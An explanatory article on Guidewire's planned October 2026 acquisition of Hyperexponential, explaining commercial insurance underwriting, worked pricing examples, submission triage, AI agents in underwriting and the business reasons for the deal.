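# Why Guidewire agreed to buy Hyperexponential in October 2026

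## The two companies and the agreement

Guidewire Software, a company in San Mateo, California, makes software that many property-and-casualty (P&C) insurers use to issue policies, bill customers and handle claims. P&C insurance covers property and liability to others, not life or health. On October 27, 2026, Guidewire agreed to pay up to $2.1 billion for Hyperexponential, a London company whose software helps insurers decide which business risks to accept and what to charge for them. Hyperexponential's market is commercial and specialty insurance, which is P&C cover for businesses, including unusual or large risks such as marine, cyber or energy.

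Insurers use the two companies' products at different stages of a policy, and much of the case for the deal depends on the gap between those stages.

### How a commercial policy comes about

A food distributor with three warehouses might want cover against fire and against claims from people hurt on its premises. It goes to a broker, who works for the buyer and knows which insurers want this sort of business. The broker prepares a submission, the set of documents used to ask an insurer for a quote. The distributor's submission would include the address, age, construction and value of each building, the goods inside, the sprinklers, the company's turnover and a list of its losses from the past several years. The broker sends it to a number of insurers, often by email, as a mixture of forms, spreadsheets and PDFs. A computer can price a private driver's car insurance in seconds from a short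 set of standard questions, but commercial submissions are not standardized, so somebody at the insurer has to find the relevant facts in them.

Staff then do a first sort, checking whether the insurer writes this kind of business, whether another broker has already sent in the same client, and whether the case looks worth an underwriter's time. Insurers turn down many submissions at this point, or never answer them. Brokers may notice the Guidewire deal here. Snape (2026) suggested in *Faster quotes, faster declines?* that the deal could change what happens to a submission before an underwriter sees it.

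Whatever survives goes to underwriting, where the insurer decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. If one warehouse stands on a flood plain, the underwriter may exclude flood damage. They may also raise the deductible (the part of each loss that the client bears) or send an engineer to inspect the sprinklers. The insurer's actuaries build a pricing model, largely from past claims, to calculate a technical price, which is the premium that covers expected losses, expenses and a target profit. The underwriter can charge a different premium, perhaps because a rival is quoting 10% less, the client has been with the insurer for twenty years, or the underwriter knows something about the site that the model doesn't account for. The underwriter needs a senior colleague's approval for risks above a certain size, and several insurers often share the largest risks.

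If the client accepts the quote, the insurer binds the cover, which commits it to pay valid claims. The work is then largely administrative. The insurer issues the policy, sends invoices, records any changes, such as a fourth warehouse, and usually offers a renewal a year later. If a warehouse burns, a claims handler checks that the policy covers the fire, estimates the cost and arranges payment. The insurer starts to learn whether its price was right only at this stage. It usually judges this by the loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premium earned. In liability insurance, claims can take years to come in.

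A core system is the software in which an insurer does that administrative work. It holds the names, limits, dates, premiums, invoices and claims payments, which must be exact because the insurer's accounts and legal obligations depend on them. Most of the decisions that need judgment come before binding, such as whether to quote, which terms to offer and how far to depart from the technical price. Claims handling also requires judgment, for example in deciding whether an exclusion applies or what a ruined stock of food was worth.

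The boundary is blurred. In its quarterly filing for the period to January 31, 2025, Guidewire called its core products "transactional systems of record" and counted underwriting among the functions they support. A core system can issue a corner shop's policy by applying fixed rules, without an underwriter. If the policy covers three warehouses, one of them on a flood plain, an underwriter is more likely to work out the price in a separate tool, of the kind Hyperexponential sells, and enter the result in the core system.

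### Guidewire

Guidewire was founded in 2001 and has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 2012. More than 570 insurers in 44 countries use its products, according to the annual results that Guidewire (2026) published on September 3. They range from some of the largest insurance groups in the world to insurers that operate in a single state. Its main product, InsuranceSuite, consists of three applications, PolicyCenter, BillingCenter and ClaimCenter, which insurers can use separately or together. A second product, InsuranceNow, combines policy, billing and claims work in a single application.

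Insurers run their daily business on this software, so they investigate thoroughly before choosing, and Guidewire warns its investors about long sales cycles. Customers seem to stay once they have chosen. Jeff Cooper, Guidewire's chief financial officer, said the company lost a smaller share of its recurring revenue in fiscal 2026 than in any year since it began measuring this. Guidewire generally bases its fees on direct written premium, which is roughly what an insurer charges its own policyholders before any reinsurance, so an insurer that puts more premium through the software can expect to pay more.

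Under the older arrangement, customers installed the software on their own machines and updated it themselves, usually with help from consultants. Guidewire now prefers to run the software for them in the cloud and to sell access by subscription, typically with a first term of three to five years. Most new sales are of this kind. The change is easy to see in the revenue that Guidewire reported for fiscal 2024 and that Guidewire reported for the two years after it (in millions of dollars; each fiscal year ends on July 31):

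| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription and support | 549.1 | 731.3 | 970.9 |
| License | 250.2 | 251.9 | 234.6 |
| Services | 181.2 | 219.2 | 269.9 |
| Total revenue | 980.5 | 1,202.5 | 1,475.4 |
| Annual recurring revenue at year end | 872 | 1,041 | 1,242 |

Subscription and support made up 56% of revenue in fiscal 2024 and 66% in fiscal 2026, while the share from licenses fell from 26% to 16%. In *What Guidewire's record year tells brokers about their carriers*, Rosanes (2026) attributed the fall in license revenue to insurers moving to the cloud rather than leaving. That seems right, though Rosanes describes the old contracts as perpetual licenses, while Guidewire's filing describes term licenses, which run for a fixed period and then come up for renewal. The difference affects how to read the last row of the table.

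Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscription and similar recurring contracts in force on a given date. Software companies like it because switching customers from one kind of contract to another can distort ordinary revenue. Guidewire typically books the revenue from a term license when it makes the software available to the customer, but spreads subscription revenue evenly over the contract. An insurer that moves to a cloud subscription can therefore reduce Guidewire's revenue for a year even if it has agreed to pay more overall. By contrast, if an insurer signs a subscription worth $2 million a year, ARR rises by $2 million once the contract takes effect, regardless of how much revenue Guidewire recognizes that quarter.

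Guidewire counts term licenses, subscriptions, support and hosting in ARR, but not perpetual licenses or professional services. Because term licenses are already counted, a customer that moves from one to the cloud adds only the increase in its yearly fee.

At the end of fiscal 2026, ARR was $1,242 million, 19% more than a year before, at July 2025 exchange rates. At July 2026 rates it was $1,237 million. Guidewire also publishes "fully ramped" ARR, which includes the fixed price increases that customers have already agreed to within the first five years of their contracts. That figure was $1,578 million. Both measures warrant some caution because no accounting standard defines them, Guidewire chooses what they include, and its management uses them, among other metrics, to determine executives' incentive pay. They are still the best guide to the size of the business, and Guidewire has stated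 its forecasts for the acquisition in terms of ARR.

Guidewire had begun adding AI to its core systems before the deal. In August 2026 it launched Qusar, a release with tools for running AI agents inside those systems. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Rosanes reported that the release included one agent that summarizes claims for claims handlers and another that helps with policy changes. Both work on policies that the insurer has already issued.

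### Hyperexponential

Hyperexponential is much younger and smaller than Guidewire. Amrit Santhirasenan, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2017. Actuaries use its software to build pricing models, and underwriters use those models to price individual risks.

Its named customers include Aviva and Allianz, two large European general insurers, and Beazley and Markel, which are better known for specialty business. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that has represented the company, also lists the German group HDI and Conduit Re, a Bermuda reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). These are large or specialized firms that take on risks for which a standard rate table is of little use.

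Hyperexponential raised $73 million in a funding round in January 2024. Its backers include the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Battery Ventures.

Hyperexponential tends to describe its size in terms of its customers' business, and says its software has powered underwriting decisions on more than $75 billion of commercial P&C premium a year. Policyholders pay that money to insurers, and Hyperexponential's own revenue can only be a small fraction of it. The total also doesn't show how much the software influenced each decision, because it might include cases where the underwriter overrode the model's price as well as cases where the underwriter followed it exactly.

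### The agreement

Guidewire is buying all the shares of Hyperexponential for $1.7 billion in cash, plus up to $400 million that depends on recurring revenue after the closing. The terms appear in EconoTimes' *Guidewire Agrees to Buy hyperexponential for Up to $2.1 Billion* (2026), which draws on Guidewire's filing. The base price may change somewhat with Hyperexponential's working capital, cash and debt, and with certain retention amounts. Guidewire will pay with its own cash and a new $1 billion loan from Bank of America and Citibank. The agreement has no closing conditions, so Guidewire would still have to find the money if the banks did not lend. Guidewire expected to close in the second quarter of its fiscal 2027, which runs from November 2026 through January 2027. In its announcement, Guidewire (2026) presented the purchase as a way to lead a shift to "agentic underwriting", its term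 for underwriting in which AI agents carry out steps of assessing, pricing and deciding on risks. The agents are to work alongside underwriters, according to Claims Journal's *Guidewire Buying UK Insurance AI Firm Hyperexponential* (2026).

The $400 million is an earnout, a part of the purchase price that the buyer pays only if the purchased business meets agreed targets after closing. Earnouts are a common compromise when sellers expect fast growth and want to be paid for it, but the buyer is less sure. They also have well-known problems. After closing, the buyer controls the budget and the sales force, which partly determine whether the targets are met, and any sellers who stay on have a reason to raise the measured figure at the expense of other things the business needs.

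Guidewire also distinguishes two kinds of growth. Inorganic growth comes from adding a purchased company's revenue, and organic growth comes from selling more afterwards. If a company with $1,000 million of ARR buys another with $50 million and ends the year at $1,180 million, it has grown by 18%, of which five percentage points are inorganic and 13 are organic. The next year, the $50 million is part of the starting figure, so the combined company has to grow by winning new customers or selling more to the ones it has. Guidewire forecasts at least 6.5 percentage points of inorganic ARR growth from the deal in fiscal 2027, and at least 1.5 points of organic growth starting in fiscal 2028. Organic growth is a better test of whether the two companies do more business together than they would have done apart, because any buyer with enough money can produce inorganic growth.

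They were not strangers before the deal, and the events so far run as follows:

- Before October 2026: Hyperexponential is a Technology Alliance Partner in PartnerConnect, Guidewire's partner program. The two companies thus have a commercial relationship, but separate owners.
- September 3, 2026: Guidewire publishes its results for fiscal 2026, with a forecast for fiscal 2027 that does not include Hyperexponential.
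- October 27, 2026: Guidewire announces the agreement. It files the notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission at 7:05 a.m. Eastern time, before the stock market opens, according to secwatch.observer's *Guidewire to acquire hyperexponential for $1.7B cash, up to $400M contingent* (2026), an automated summary of the filing.
- December 3, 2026: Guidewire (2026) announces its results for the quarter that ended on October 31. Revenue is $381 million and ARR is $1.26 billion, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Q1 2027* (2026). Hyperexponential contributes nothing to either figure, because the purchase is still pending.
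- December 2026: Guidewire expects to close the purchase. It had not done so when it reported on December 3.

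## How Hyperexponential's software prices and selects risks

Hyperexponential began with pricing software. Its Renew product lets insurers build, deploy and refine actuarial pricing models, according to Lloyd's, the London insurance market whose accelerator program the company once joined. The company has since added tools that read and sort submissions before an underwriter opens them, and others that track the whole portfolio of policies after pricing. Hyperexponential's *Underwriting workbench guide* calls the combination a "workbench" and places it above the policy administration system, the part of a core system that issues policies and keeps their records.

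Almost all public detail about the product comes from the company's own web pages, most of them undated and written to sell it. They explain fairly well how the parts fit together but include very little about how often any part fails, so an outsider has to infer the likely failures from the design.

### Reading and sorting submissions

The software first turns the food distributor's submission into data. Hyperexponential's *What is AI Submission Ingestion for Insurance?* describes how the software gathers the documents, extracts the useful fields, matches each one to the insurer's own data format, checks the result for gaps and contradictions, and passes it on. Older tools relied on optical character recognition and needed a lot of extra work when submissions arrived in varied formats. Large language models handle this variety better, and can usually match "sum insured" in one broker's spreadsheet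 with "TIV" (total insured value) in another's, which means the same thing.

The output is a structured record that the pricing model can use without anyone retyping it. A tired assistant retyping the data can miss a location or enter the wrong limit as easily as a program can.

The next step is triage, the sorting of submissions. Hyperexponential's *What is submission triage in insurance?* recommends that insurers treat three questions separately: whether the submission is complete, whether the insurer should look at it at all, and where it should go and how urgently. The second question covers duplicates, conflicts and compliance problems. To answer the third, the software compares the submission with the insurer's appetite, which is the kind of business the insurer wants, based on factors such as industry, location, type of cover and loss history.

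The insurer writes the appetite rules itself. Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Automation & Operations Platform* describes the triage and routing rules as deterministic, so the same facts always produce the same result. A language model may have extracted those facts, but it doesn't set the insurer's appetite.

The software then scores the submissions that pass. Hyperexponential suggests scoring both the chance of winning the business and, using a rough early price, whether the business is worth winning. A submission can score well on the first and badly on the second. For example, an insurer may have an excellent chance of winning the food distributor only because the flood plain has put off its rivals. A mock-up in Hyperexponential's *Elevating the craft of underwriting* shows the resulting queue of four cyber insurance submissions, three with prices between £14,180 and £82,400 and one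 held for review.

Each insurer chooses how much of this to automate. The software can decline a submission that is clearly outside the rules before any underwriter sees it. Hyperexponential advises sending borderline submissions to a person, including those with missing information or unusual features.

AI underwriting systems are known to struggle when information is missing. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) compared systems on cases that might be processed without human review. An agentic system did best overall, and its advantage was largest where information was missing or the rules took several steps to apply. Simpler systems were more prone to approve such cases without enough support.

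Wrongly declined submissions are harder to find. Hyperexponential recommends that insurers tune their scoring by reviewing high-scoring submissions that never became policies and poor ones that still reached underwriters. Neither group includes good risks that the software declined on arrival. To find those, an insurer would need an underwriter to read a sample of its automatic declines. This is feasible because the software logs declines with their reasons, but it uses expensive underwriting time that the system was meant to save.

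### Assessing the risk

A submission that passes triage needs more facts than the broker supplied, so the software can add outside data on the site, its hazards and past losses. Hyperexponential's *hx for actuaries* mentions connections to RMS and AIR, two suppliers of catastrophe models, which simulate events such as hurricanes and floods to estimate the damage they would cause.

The software also shows the underwriter what the insurer already covers. If the insurer covers six warehouses on a flood plain, a seventh there is a worse risk for it than for a competitor that covers none, even at the same price. Hyperexponential's *Price with precision* describes an AI assistant, the Underwriting Agent, that can stress-test rates, point out the main portfolio effects and draft an explanation for the broker or an auditor.

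The underwriter ends up with a fuller file but still has to decide whether to take the risk and on what terms. Most potential errors are mundane. The software might match the address to the building next door, or use the whole postal district's flood score for a warehouse that stands on a rise. An AI summary might leave out the one line in an engineer's report that mentions a disconnected sprinkler, and an underwriter who reads only the summary would have no way to notice. Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Workbench* describes how the system records the underwriter's reasoning together with the data on screen at the time. That record helps a reviewer reconstruct a bad decision afterwards but is less useful for preventing one.

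### From expected loss to quote

People in insurance sometimes use "pricing" and "rating" interchangeably. Moody's *Simplifying commercial property insurance pricing using UnderwriteIQ* separates three figures. The first is the technical premium, or what the risk costs to insure. The second is a standard set of rates, often called manual or filed rates, which the insurer bases on that cost and on competitive considerations. The third is the premium the underwriter offers after adjusting the result for the individual risk and the state of the market. Pricing usually means the whole process, while rating is the middle step, in which a formula applies standard rates and adjustment factors to the facts of a risk.

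Take one of the distributor's three warehouses and price it alone, with invented figures. Suppose that there is a 2% chance each year of a serious loss, and that such a loss would cost $600,000 on average. The expected loss is 2% of $600,000, or $12,000 a year. The insurer spends 30% of each premium on expenses, including commission and salaries, and wants to keep 8% as profit. Claims therefore have to fit into the remaining 62%:

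Technical price = expected loss ÷ (1 − expense share − profit share)

= $12,000 ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.08) = $19,355

Expenses and profit are shares of the premium, not the loss, so adding 38% to the expected loss gives a premium that is too low. Of the resulting $16,560, about $6,300 would go to expenses and profit, leaving only about $10,300 for claims that should average $12,000.

The underwriter decides to quote $18,000 to win the business, which is 93% of the technical price. The expected claims are still $12,000, and if expenses remain at 30% of premium, they come to $5,400. That leaves $600 for profit instead of about $1,550, so a 7% discount has removed around three-fifths of the profit. The quote might still be sensible, for instance if the underwriter knows that the client has just replaced the wiring.

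Conventional code does this arithmetic in Hyperexponential's software. The underwriter sees the technical price, tries out different terms and chooses the final price. According to Hyperexponential's *hx Renew for actuaries*, dashboards then compare technical and achieved prices, for single risks and for the portfolio. An insurer can also set authority limits, such as letting a junior underwriter go down to 90% of the technical price and requiring a senior colleague's approval for anything lower. Hyperexponential's *Underwriting & Decisioning Platform* describes how the software routes cases to the right person under such limits.

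The rating formula can produce the wrong price if a building is misclassified. A food distributor may well run a cold store, and some cold stores have insulated wall panels that burn fiercely. If the record lists the building as an ordinary warehouse, the formula will apply the wrong factor every time.

The assumptions behind the formula can also be wrong. If the true chance of a serious loss is 3% rather than 2%, the expected loss is $18,000, and the underwriter's quote covers the claims but leaves nothing for expenses. No one could discover this from a single warehouse, which would have a serious loss every 33 years on average instead of every 50. With 1,000 similar warehouses, the insurer would expect 20 losses a year and get about 30. Chance alone would often move the total by four or five, so one year with 30 losses would suggest that the 2% estimate was too low but wouldn't prove it.

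### A wrong number in a good formula

Suppose the $600,000 average loss is the pricing model's estimate of 20% of the total insured value, with the building worth $1.5 million and the goods inside worth another $1.5 million. The broker's spreadsheet lists the goods twice, once in the building's row and again on a separate contents sheet. The software reads every number correctly but adds the goods in twice. The insured value becomes $4.5 million, and the assumed average loss rises to $900,000.

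The table shows the effect of this error and of the opposite one, in which the software overlooks $1 million of goods. The last column assumes that the underwriter again quotes 93% of the technical price.

| | Insured value | Average loss | Expected loss | Technical price | Quote at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | $3.0 million | $600,000 | $12,000 | $19,355 | $18,000 |
| Goods counted twice | $4.5 million | $900,000 | $18,000 | $29,032 | $27,000 |
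| Some goods overlooked | $2.0 million | $400,000 | $8,000 | $12,903 | $12,000 |

Several checks could catch the double count, but three others might miss it. Extraction software usually attaches a confidence score to each field, and Hyperexponential recommends sending low-confidence fields to an underwriter before they reach pricing. The scores here could well be high, because the software read each figure correctly. Comparing the building's value with an outside estimate of the rebuilding cost wouldn't reveal the error, because that value is right. Checking the price per dollar of insured value wouldn't help either, because the price and the insured value have both risen by half and the ratio is still about 0.65%.

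The error is probably best caught at the validation step, before pricing. If the application form gives a total of $3 million and the software has $4.5 million, a simple rule can stop the case for someone to review. At a renewal, the software can also compare the new value with last year's and flag a 50% jump. If these checks miss the error, an underwriter may find $29,032 odd for a building of that size, but only if one sees the case.

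Hyperexponential advises insurers to concentrate human review on the fields that most affect appetite and price, because reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of automating the work. That seems right, and insured value is clearly one of those fields. But a threshold for confidence scores is useful only if the scores are accurate. If the software marks a group of fields as 95% certain, about 19 in 20 should be correct, and an insurer has to test this on its own brokers' submissions.

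The two errors in the table also have different consequences. At $27,000, the distributor would most likely go to another insurer, and this one would lose a customer without finding out why. At $12,000, the broker would gladly accept, and the insurer would get the business at a price that covers the expected claims but none of the expenses. Since buyers tend to accept prices that are too low and refuse prices that are too high, the policies an insurer writes will contain more of its low errors than its high ones. A surprisingly low quote therefore deserves at least as much checking as a high one.

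### How actuaries build and change the models

Many insurers used to keep their pricing models in spreadsheets, often one for each line of business. Actuaries like spreadsheets because they can change them quickly and see every formula. But an actuary who improved a model had to send a new file to every underwriter, and some might keep using the old one. The data underwriters entered tended to stay in thousands of separate files. Stuart Quinlan of Conduit Re, a customer, complained that with Excel "everything gets trapped in a spreadsheet".

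Hyperexponential replaces the workbook with a program in Python, a general-purpose programming language. Its training outline, *Developer Pathway*, describes how a beginner builds a pricing tool from a simple liability rater. The student first creates example data and builds the screen that underwriters will use. The student then imports the parameter files, which hold the numbers that actuaries change most often, such as rates and factors. Next, the student adjusts the data schema, which defines the facts the tool stores and their form, and writes the rating algorithm before finishing the tool.

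For the warehouse, the schema would include the address, the construction type and the insured value. The parameters would include the 2% chance of loss, the 20% damage assumption and the 30% and 8% shares, and the algorithm would multiply and divide them. If the insurer raised its profit target from 8% to 10%, the actuary would change one parameter and the technical price would become $20,000. Real models are far more complicated, but they also benefit from keeping the numbers separate from the code.

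Before releasing a change, the actuary can run the model on a batch of policies, try what-if cases and use regression tests, which rerun old examples to check for unexpected changes in the results. Test and live versions exist side by side. When the insurer approves a new version, underwriters, other systems and AI agents all start to use it, according to Hyperexponential's *Insurance Rating & Calculation Engine*. George Murphy, a pricing manager at the insurer Antares, said changes that used to take two to four weeks now took less than one.

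These tests check the model, so they wouldn't catch the double-counted goods, where the model did exactly what it should with a wrong input.

Insurers can do some of the statistical work outside Hyperexponential's software. Insurance Times (2023) reported on a partnership with Akur8, another pricing software company, that lets insurers calibrate rating factors in Akur8 and then import them into a Hyperexponential model, which adjusts them using further data and underwriters' knowledge.

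Language models are also used in this part of the work. Hyperexponential's *Build your competitive edge* advertises an AI assistant that writes, debugs and explains pricing code, and a converter that turns Excel models into Python "instantly". The company's material for actuaries is more cautious, giving four to eight weeks for most implementations and mentioning running the old and new models in parallel and comparing their results. A parallel run is a good test of whether the conversion is faithful, but it won't reveal mistakes copied from the old spreadsheet.

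An AI assistant can thus affect prices even though no language model calculates them, because code it wrote in March may price every warehouse in the portfolio until someone replaces it. The insurer relies on an actuary to understand the code before approving it, and perhaps the main risk is that actuaries begin to approve code out of habit, without checking it carefully.

The contrast with spreadsheets may also be a little out of date. InsurTech Insights' *hyperexponential Report Finds 96% of Underwriters and Actuaries Let Down* reported that only 8% of insurers in Hyperexponential's own 2024 survey were relying on traditional spreadsheets. Still, 96% of underwriters and actuaries thought their pricing technology needed an upgrade. A vendor's survey is weak evidence about the whole market, but if the 8% figure is roughly right, many new customers are replacing other software or a mix of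 tools.

### Steering the portfolio

Portfolio steering means watching all of an insurer's policies together and changing what it accepts or charges as a result. Without this, an insurer can price each warehouse sensibly and still insure too many along one river.

The inputs are the records that pricing has already created. Hyperexponential's *Portfolio & Profitability Management* describes dashboards that update with every quote and policy bound. They show measures such as the loss ratio and rate adequacy, which is essentially the premium charged as a share of the technical price. The warehouse at $18,000 would be 93% adequate. Managers can view the figures by broker, region or type of business to see where underwriters are charging too little.

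Another tool, Batch Rating, reprices many existing policies under new assumptions. If the actuaries raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a serious warehouse loss to 2.5%, the technical price for the distributor's building goes up to $24,194, and the $18,000 premium is only 74% adequate. Batch Rating recalculates the whole group at once and shows which policies have changed most. According to Hyperexponential's *Introducing Batch Rating*, one customer repriced 1,000 policies in under a minute, a job that had previously taken more than two and a half hours.

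This is conventional calculation, repeated many times. AI agents can watch for anomalies and flag them. The company also describes sending signals back into triage and pricing, for example to tighten guidance on rates where they are becoming less adequate. The chief underwriting officer and the actuaries should decide appetite and rates, so an insurer would want to know which signals take effect without their approval.

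The software can update the expected loss ratio "live", as soon as an underwriter binds a policy, because it already has the premium and the model's estimate of claims. The actual loss ratio isn't known until the claims come in. If the pricing model underestimates fire claims, a dashboard that relies on the same model will underestimate them too and show a healthy portfolio. Correcting the error requires claims data, which an insurer normally keeps in its core system.

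### What the agents do and who decides

At its 2026 London event, Hyperexponential introduced hyperoperator, an AI agent that takes a submission from the broker's email to a file ready for a decision. The company wants the agent to move cases from one step to the next, which underwriters did themselves until recently. Hyperexponential said that in a live demonstration, the agent took a cyber submission to a price in under three minutes with no manual data entry.

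Wilson's *Meet hyperoperator* describes an agent that gets prices from the insurer's calculation engines instead of working them out itself. These engines are deterministic models that actuaries have built and approved. The agent hands narrower jobs, such as document extraction or research, to specialist agents. For the warehouse renewal, hyperoperator would have a specialist agent extract the data. It would then run the duplicate and appetite checks, send the insured value and construction type to the property model, get back $19,355, and prepare the file.

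This design is sensible because the separate engine always gives the same price for the same inputs, and an actuary can trace how. A language model that estimated the price directly might give $19,355 one day and $21,000 the next, and nobody could fully explain the difference. The agent can still send the wrong inputs, call the wrong model or continue when it should have stopped to consult a person.

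Insurers decide where the software must stop. The workbench guide lists three settings for each stage: straight-through, human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop. Straight-through cases move on without waiting for anyone, while human-in-the-loop cases pause until a person has reviewed them. The guide doesn't define human-over-the-loop, but the phrase usually means that a person supervises the process and can step in. Wilson says a renewal with minimal changes and rate guidance that underwriters have already approved, for example, could reach a quote with no underwriter involved. Binding the policy still requires any approvals the insurer has set up.

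Hyperexponential says that a human remains the "underwriter of record". This is straightforward when someone reviews the case. In a straight-through renewal, the person responsible may never have seen the risk, and is in effect answering for the rule that approved it. If the goods were counted twice in both years' data, the changes would look minimal, and a rule that compares one year with the last would approve the renewal.

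In his essay *Going all the way*, Hyperexponential's chief executive, Amrit Santhirasenan, writes that the company uses the same leading language models as everyone else and switches between them, so its advantage has to come from the pricing logic, workflow, controls and records of past decisions around them. He argues that most AI in underwriting has dealt with the first 20% of the work, such as reading and routing submissions, and has left the harder 80% alone. Marcus Ryu, a co-founder of Guidewire who is now a partner at Hyperexponential's backer Battery Ventures, used the same split when endorsing hyperoperator.

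The argument is plausible, but the essay's evidence comes from other fields. For example, a coding agent's score on a programming benchmark rose from 52.8% to 66.5% when its developers improved the surrounding software without changing the model. Santhirasenan also writes that language models have not been improving quickly on clients' underwriting tasks, but he gives no results. Hyperexponential sells the surrounding software, so it benefits if customers believe both claims.

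### What customers can already use

Hyperexponential uses the word "launch" loosely, including for early releases limited to selected customers. Willard (2025) reported in August 2025, in *hx unveils Portfolio Intelligence*, that the portfolio product would come out later that year. On September 17, Hyperexponential (2025) announced the launch of its triage product and described Portfolio Intelligence as already launched. But Batch Rating, the first part of Portfolio Intelligence, was at first available only in a controlled beta with selected customers. Colling explained in *Introducing Triage* that Triage also began as a preview for "design partners", customers who help shape a product. Connections to broker portals were not yet available. The company now sells both products as part of its platform but does not make clear how many customers use them.

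The pricing software is well established, and named insurers have described models they put into use. Customers were also already using specialist agents to extract data, build models and assess risks when Hyperexponential introduced hyperoperator, the agent that coordinates them. The company promised a controlled rollout of hyperoperator later in the year. Hyperexponential's *Book a Demo* now describes that rollout as under way and invites customers to request a place in an upcoming group. Guidewire is therefore buying an established pricing product and an agent that is still being released in stages, and Guidewire's talk of agentic underwriting depends heavily on that agent.

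## Why Guidewire wanted to own underwriting software

Guidewire already sells insurers software for recording policies, and it wants to add software that helps them decide which policies to write. Insurance Journal's *Guidewire to Buy UK Insurance AI Firm hyperexponential* (2026), a Reuters report, described the deal similarly, as an expansion into AI tools for assessing and pricing risk. Guidewire has also talked a lot about AI agents working through its platform. It may also be interested in the London market or want to protect itself from general AI companies, but outsiders have to infer these motives mostly from its products and analysts' questions.

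These reasons explain why Guidewire wanted underwriting software, but not why it had to buy a company that was already its partner, a year after launching its own pricing and underwriting products.

### Moving into the decision

For the food distributor, Guidewire's core system would hold the outcome of the underwriter's work: three addresses, a deductible, perhaps a flood exclusion, and a premium. It might not record why the underwriter charged $18,000 for a building with a technical price of $19,355. If the insurer had turned the distributor away at triage, the core system might have no record of that decision. Hyperexponential's software keeps records of those earlier choices. Snape said the deal brings AI underwriting tools closer to core systems.

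On Guidewire's earnings call in June 2026, four months before the deal, chief executive Mike Rosenbaum said the company was extending its platform from policy, billing and claims records into pricing and underwriting.

Guidewire had a clear commercial reason to want another product to sell, because its core business is very safe but rather slow. On Guidewire's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in March, chief financial officer Jeff Cooper said a review of five years of lost customers had found no InsuranceSuite customer paying more than $1 million a year that had chosen to replace Guidewire with another system, except where a company that had bought the insurer effectively required it. On the same call, Rosenbaum announced a new contract with one of Canada's largest private insurers, after talks that began in 2008. Guidewire can probably grow faster by selling more products to its existing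 customers than by waiting for the next insurer to replace its core system.

But only some of them need what Hyperexponential sells. State Farm and USAA, two customers that Rosenbaum named, mainly insure households and their cars, and underwriters don't assess each car individually. The best prospects are insurers that write a lot of individually priced commercial business. Guidewire has been winning more business from these insurers. In the same quarter, a top-20 commercial insurer extended Guidewire's claims software to more of its commercial and specialty lines.

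Another argument for owning underwriting software is that Guidewire's existing software often holds the claims data insurers need to correct their pricing models. If warehouse fires are more common than a model assumed, an actuary who can see the claims beside the original pricing data can find out whether all warehouses burn more often than expected or only cold stores do.

This is useful, but an insurer that has both products can already move its claims data into its pricing models. The hard part is the tedious work of matching each claim to the right building, which the claims system may list under a different address, and to the facts the underwriter had when pricing the policy. A company that owned both products could do this matching once, for every customer, but it wouldn't have any claims that the insurer lacks.

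### AI agents as users of the platform

On October 27, the same morning it announced the purchase, Guidewire (2026) launched what it called a new platform approach to agentic insurance at its Connections conference in Las Vegas, promising insurers an "open, secure, and complete" core platform. More than 3,500 insurance professionals attended the conference, according to 24/7 Wall St. The next day, Hughes (2026), in *Guidewire eyes AI agents as consumers of platform*, quoted Rosenbaum as saying the company was starting to think of agents as "sort of first-party consumers of this platform".

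Rosenbaum seems to use "consumers" to mean users in their own right, like a claims handler or an underwriter. An agent is harder to plan for than an ordinary program, which sends the same few requests every day. An agent renewing the distributor's policy might look up last year's terms, find a small fire claim, ask for the engineer's report, get a new price and instruct the policy system to issue the renewal. The platform has to establish which agent is asking, on whose authority, and what it may change. Somebody also has to be able to reconstruct what the agent did if the distributor complains.

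Guidewire had already given AI agents some access to its software. In March Rosenbaum mentioned its MCP servers, connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI models access to other software. In June he said that connecting these to tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had made engineers who work with Guidewire's software much more productive. An insurer can't learn much from this about agents that underwrite, because it concerns agents that write and configure software.

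Guidewire also has less to lose from AI agents than many software companies do. A supplier that charges per user loses revenue when agents replace some of those users. Guidewire charges a percentage of premium, and Rosenbaum stressed in March that it had never charged per user. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer writes $2 billion of premium and pays Guidewire 0.1% of it, or $2 million a year. If agents let the insurer cut its underwriters from 200 to 100, a supplier with per-user fees loses half its income from that customer. Guidewire still receives $2 million, and it gets more if the agents help the insurer write more business.

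Underwriting software fits this plan well. An agent that can issue the distributor's policy but can't price it has to use another system for the most valuable step. Hyperexponential has both a pricing engine and an agent, hyperoperator, that can already call it. But this is more a reason to connect the systems well than to own Hyperexponential, since on an open platform an agent could get its price from Hyperexponential whoever owned it.

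### A foothold in London

London, Hyperexponential's home market, is unusually attractive for a seller of underwriting software because its insurers and brokers, many of them trading at Lloyd's, specialize in large and odd risks that an underwriter has to price one at a time. Hyperexponential's customers include Beazley and other specialty insurers, the sort of firms Guidewire would have found hard to win quickly.

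Guidewire had already tried to provide underwriting software itself. In October 2022, it launched a product for the London market at a Lloyd's briefing with speakers from Generali, Liberty Specialty Markets and QBE, and described it as covering insurers' needs from end to end (Guidewire, 2022). Buying a London specialist four years later suggests that this product fell short, though Guidewire could also be building on a success.

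Any gap in Guidewire's British business is more likely to be in specialty insurance than in the market as a whole. Aviva, which Rosenbaum called the country's largest insurer, agreed in the quarter to January 2026 to move everything it runs on Guidewire to the cloud. The next quarter, a UK insurer that belongs to a global group chose Guidewire's claims software. Even in specialty insurance, Guidewire and Hyperexponential seem to share customers. Guidewire gave Beazley one of its three innovation awards for the year on October 28, the day after announcing the deal (Guidewire, 2026).

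Pricing software may be an easier way into an insurer than a core system. An actuary can start with one line of business, say cyber, and add marine later. Hyperexponential quotes four to eight weeks for most implementations, whereas Rosenbaum told investors that selling and installing core systems almost always takes years. A vendor's own estimate deserves some suspicion, but the gap is very large.

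It's less clear that an insurer that likes the pricing software will go on to buy a core system from the same company. Actuaries and underwriters choose pricing software, but a core system also has to satisfy the people who run claims, finance and IT. Acquiring Hyperexponential's London customers is therefore a convincing motive for the deal, but selling them PolicyCenter is a weaker one.

### Protection from other suppliers of AI

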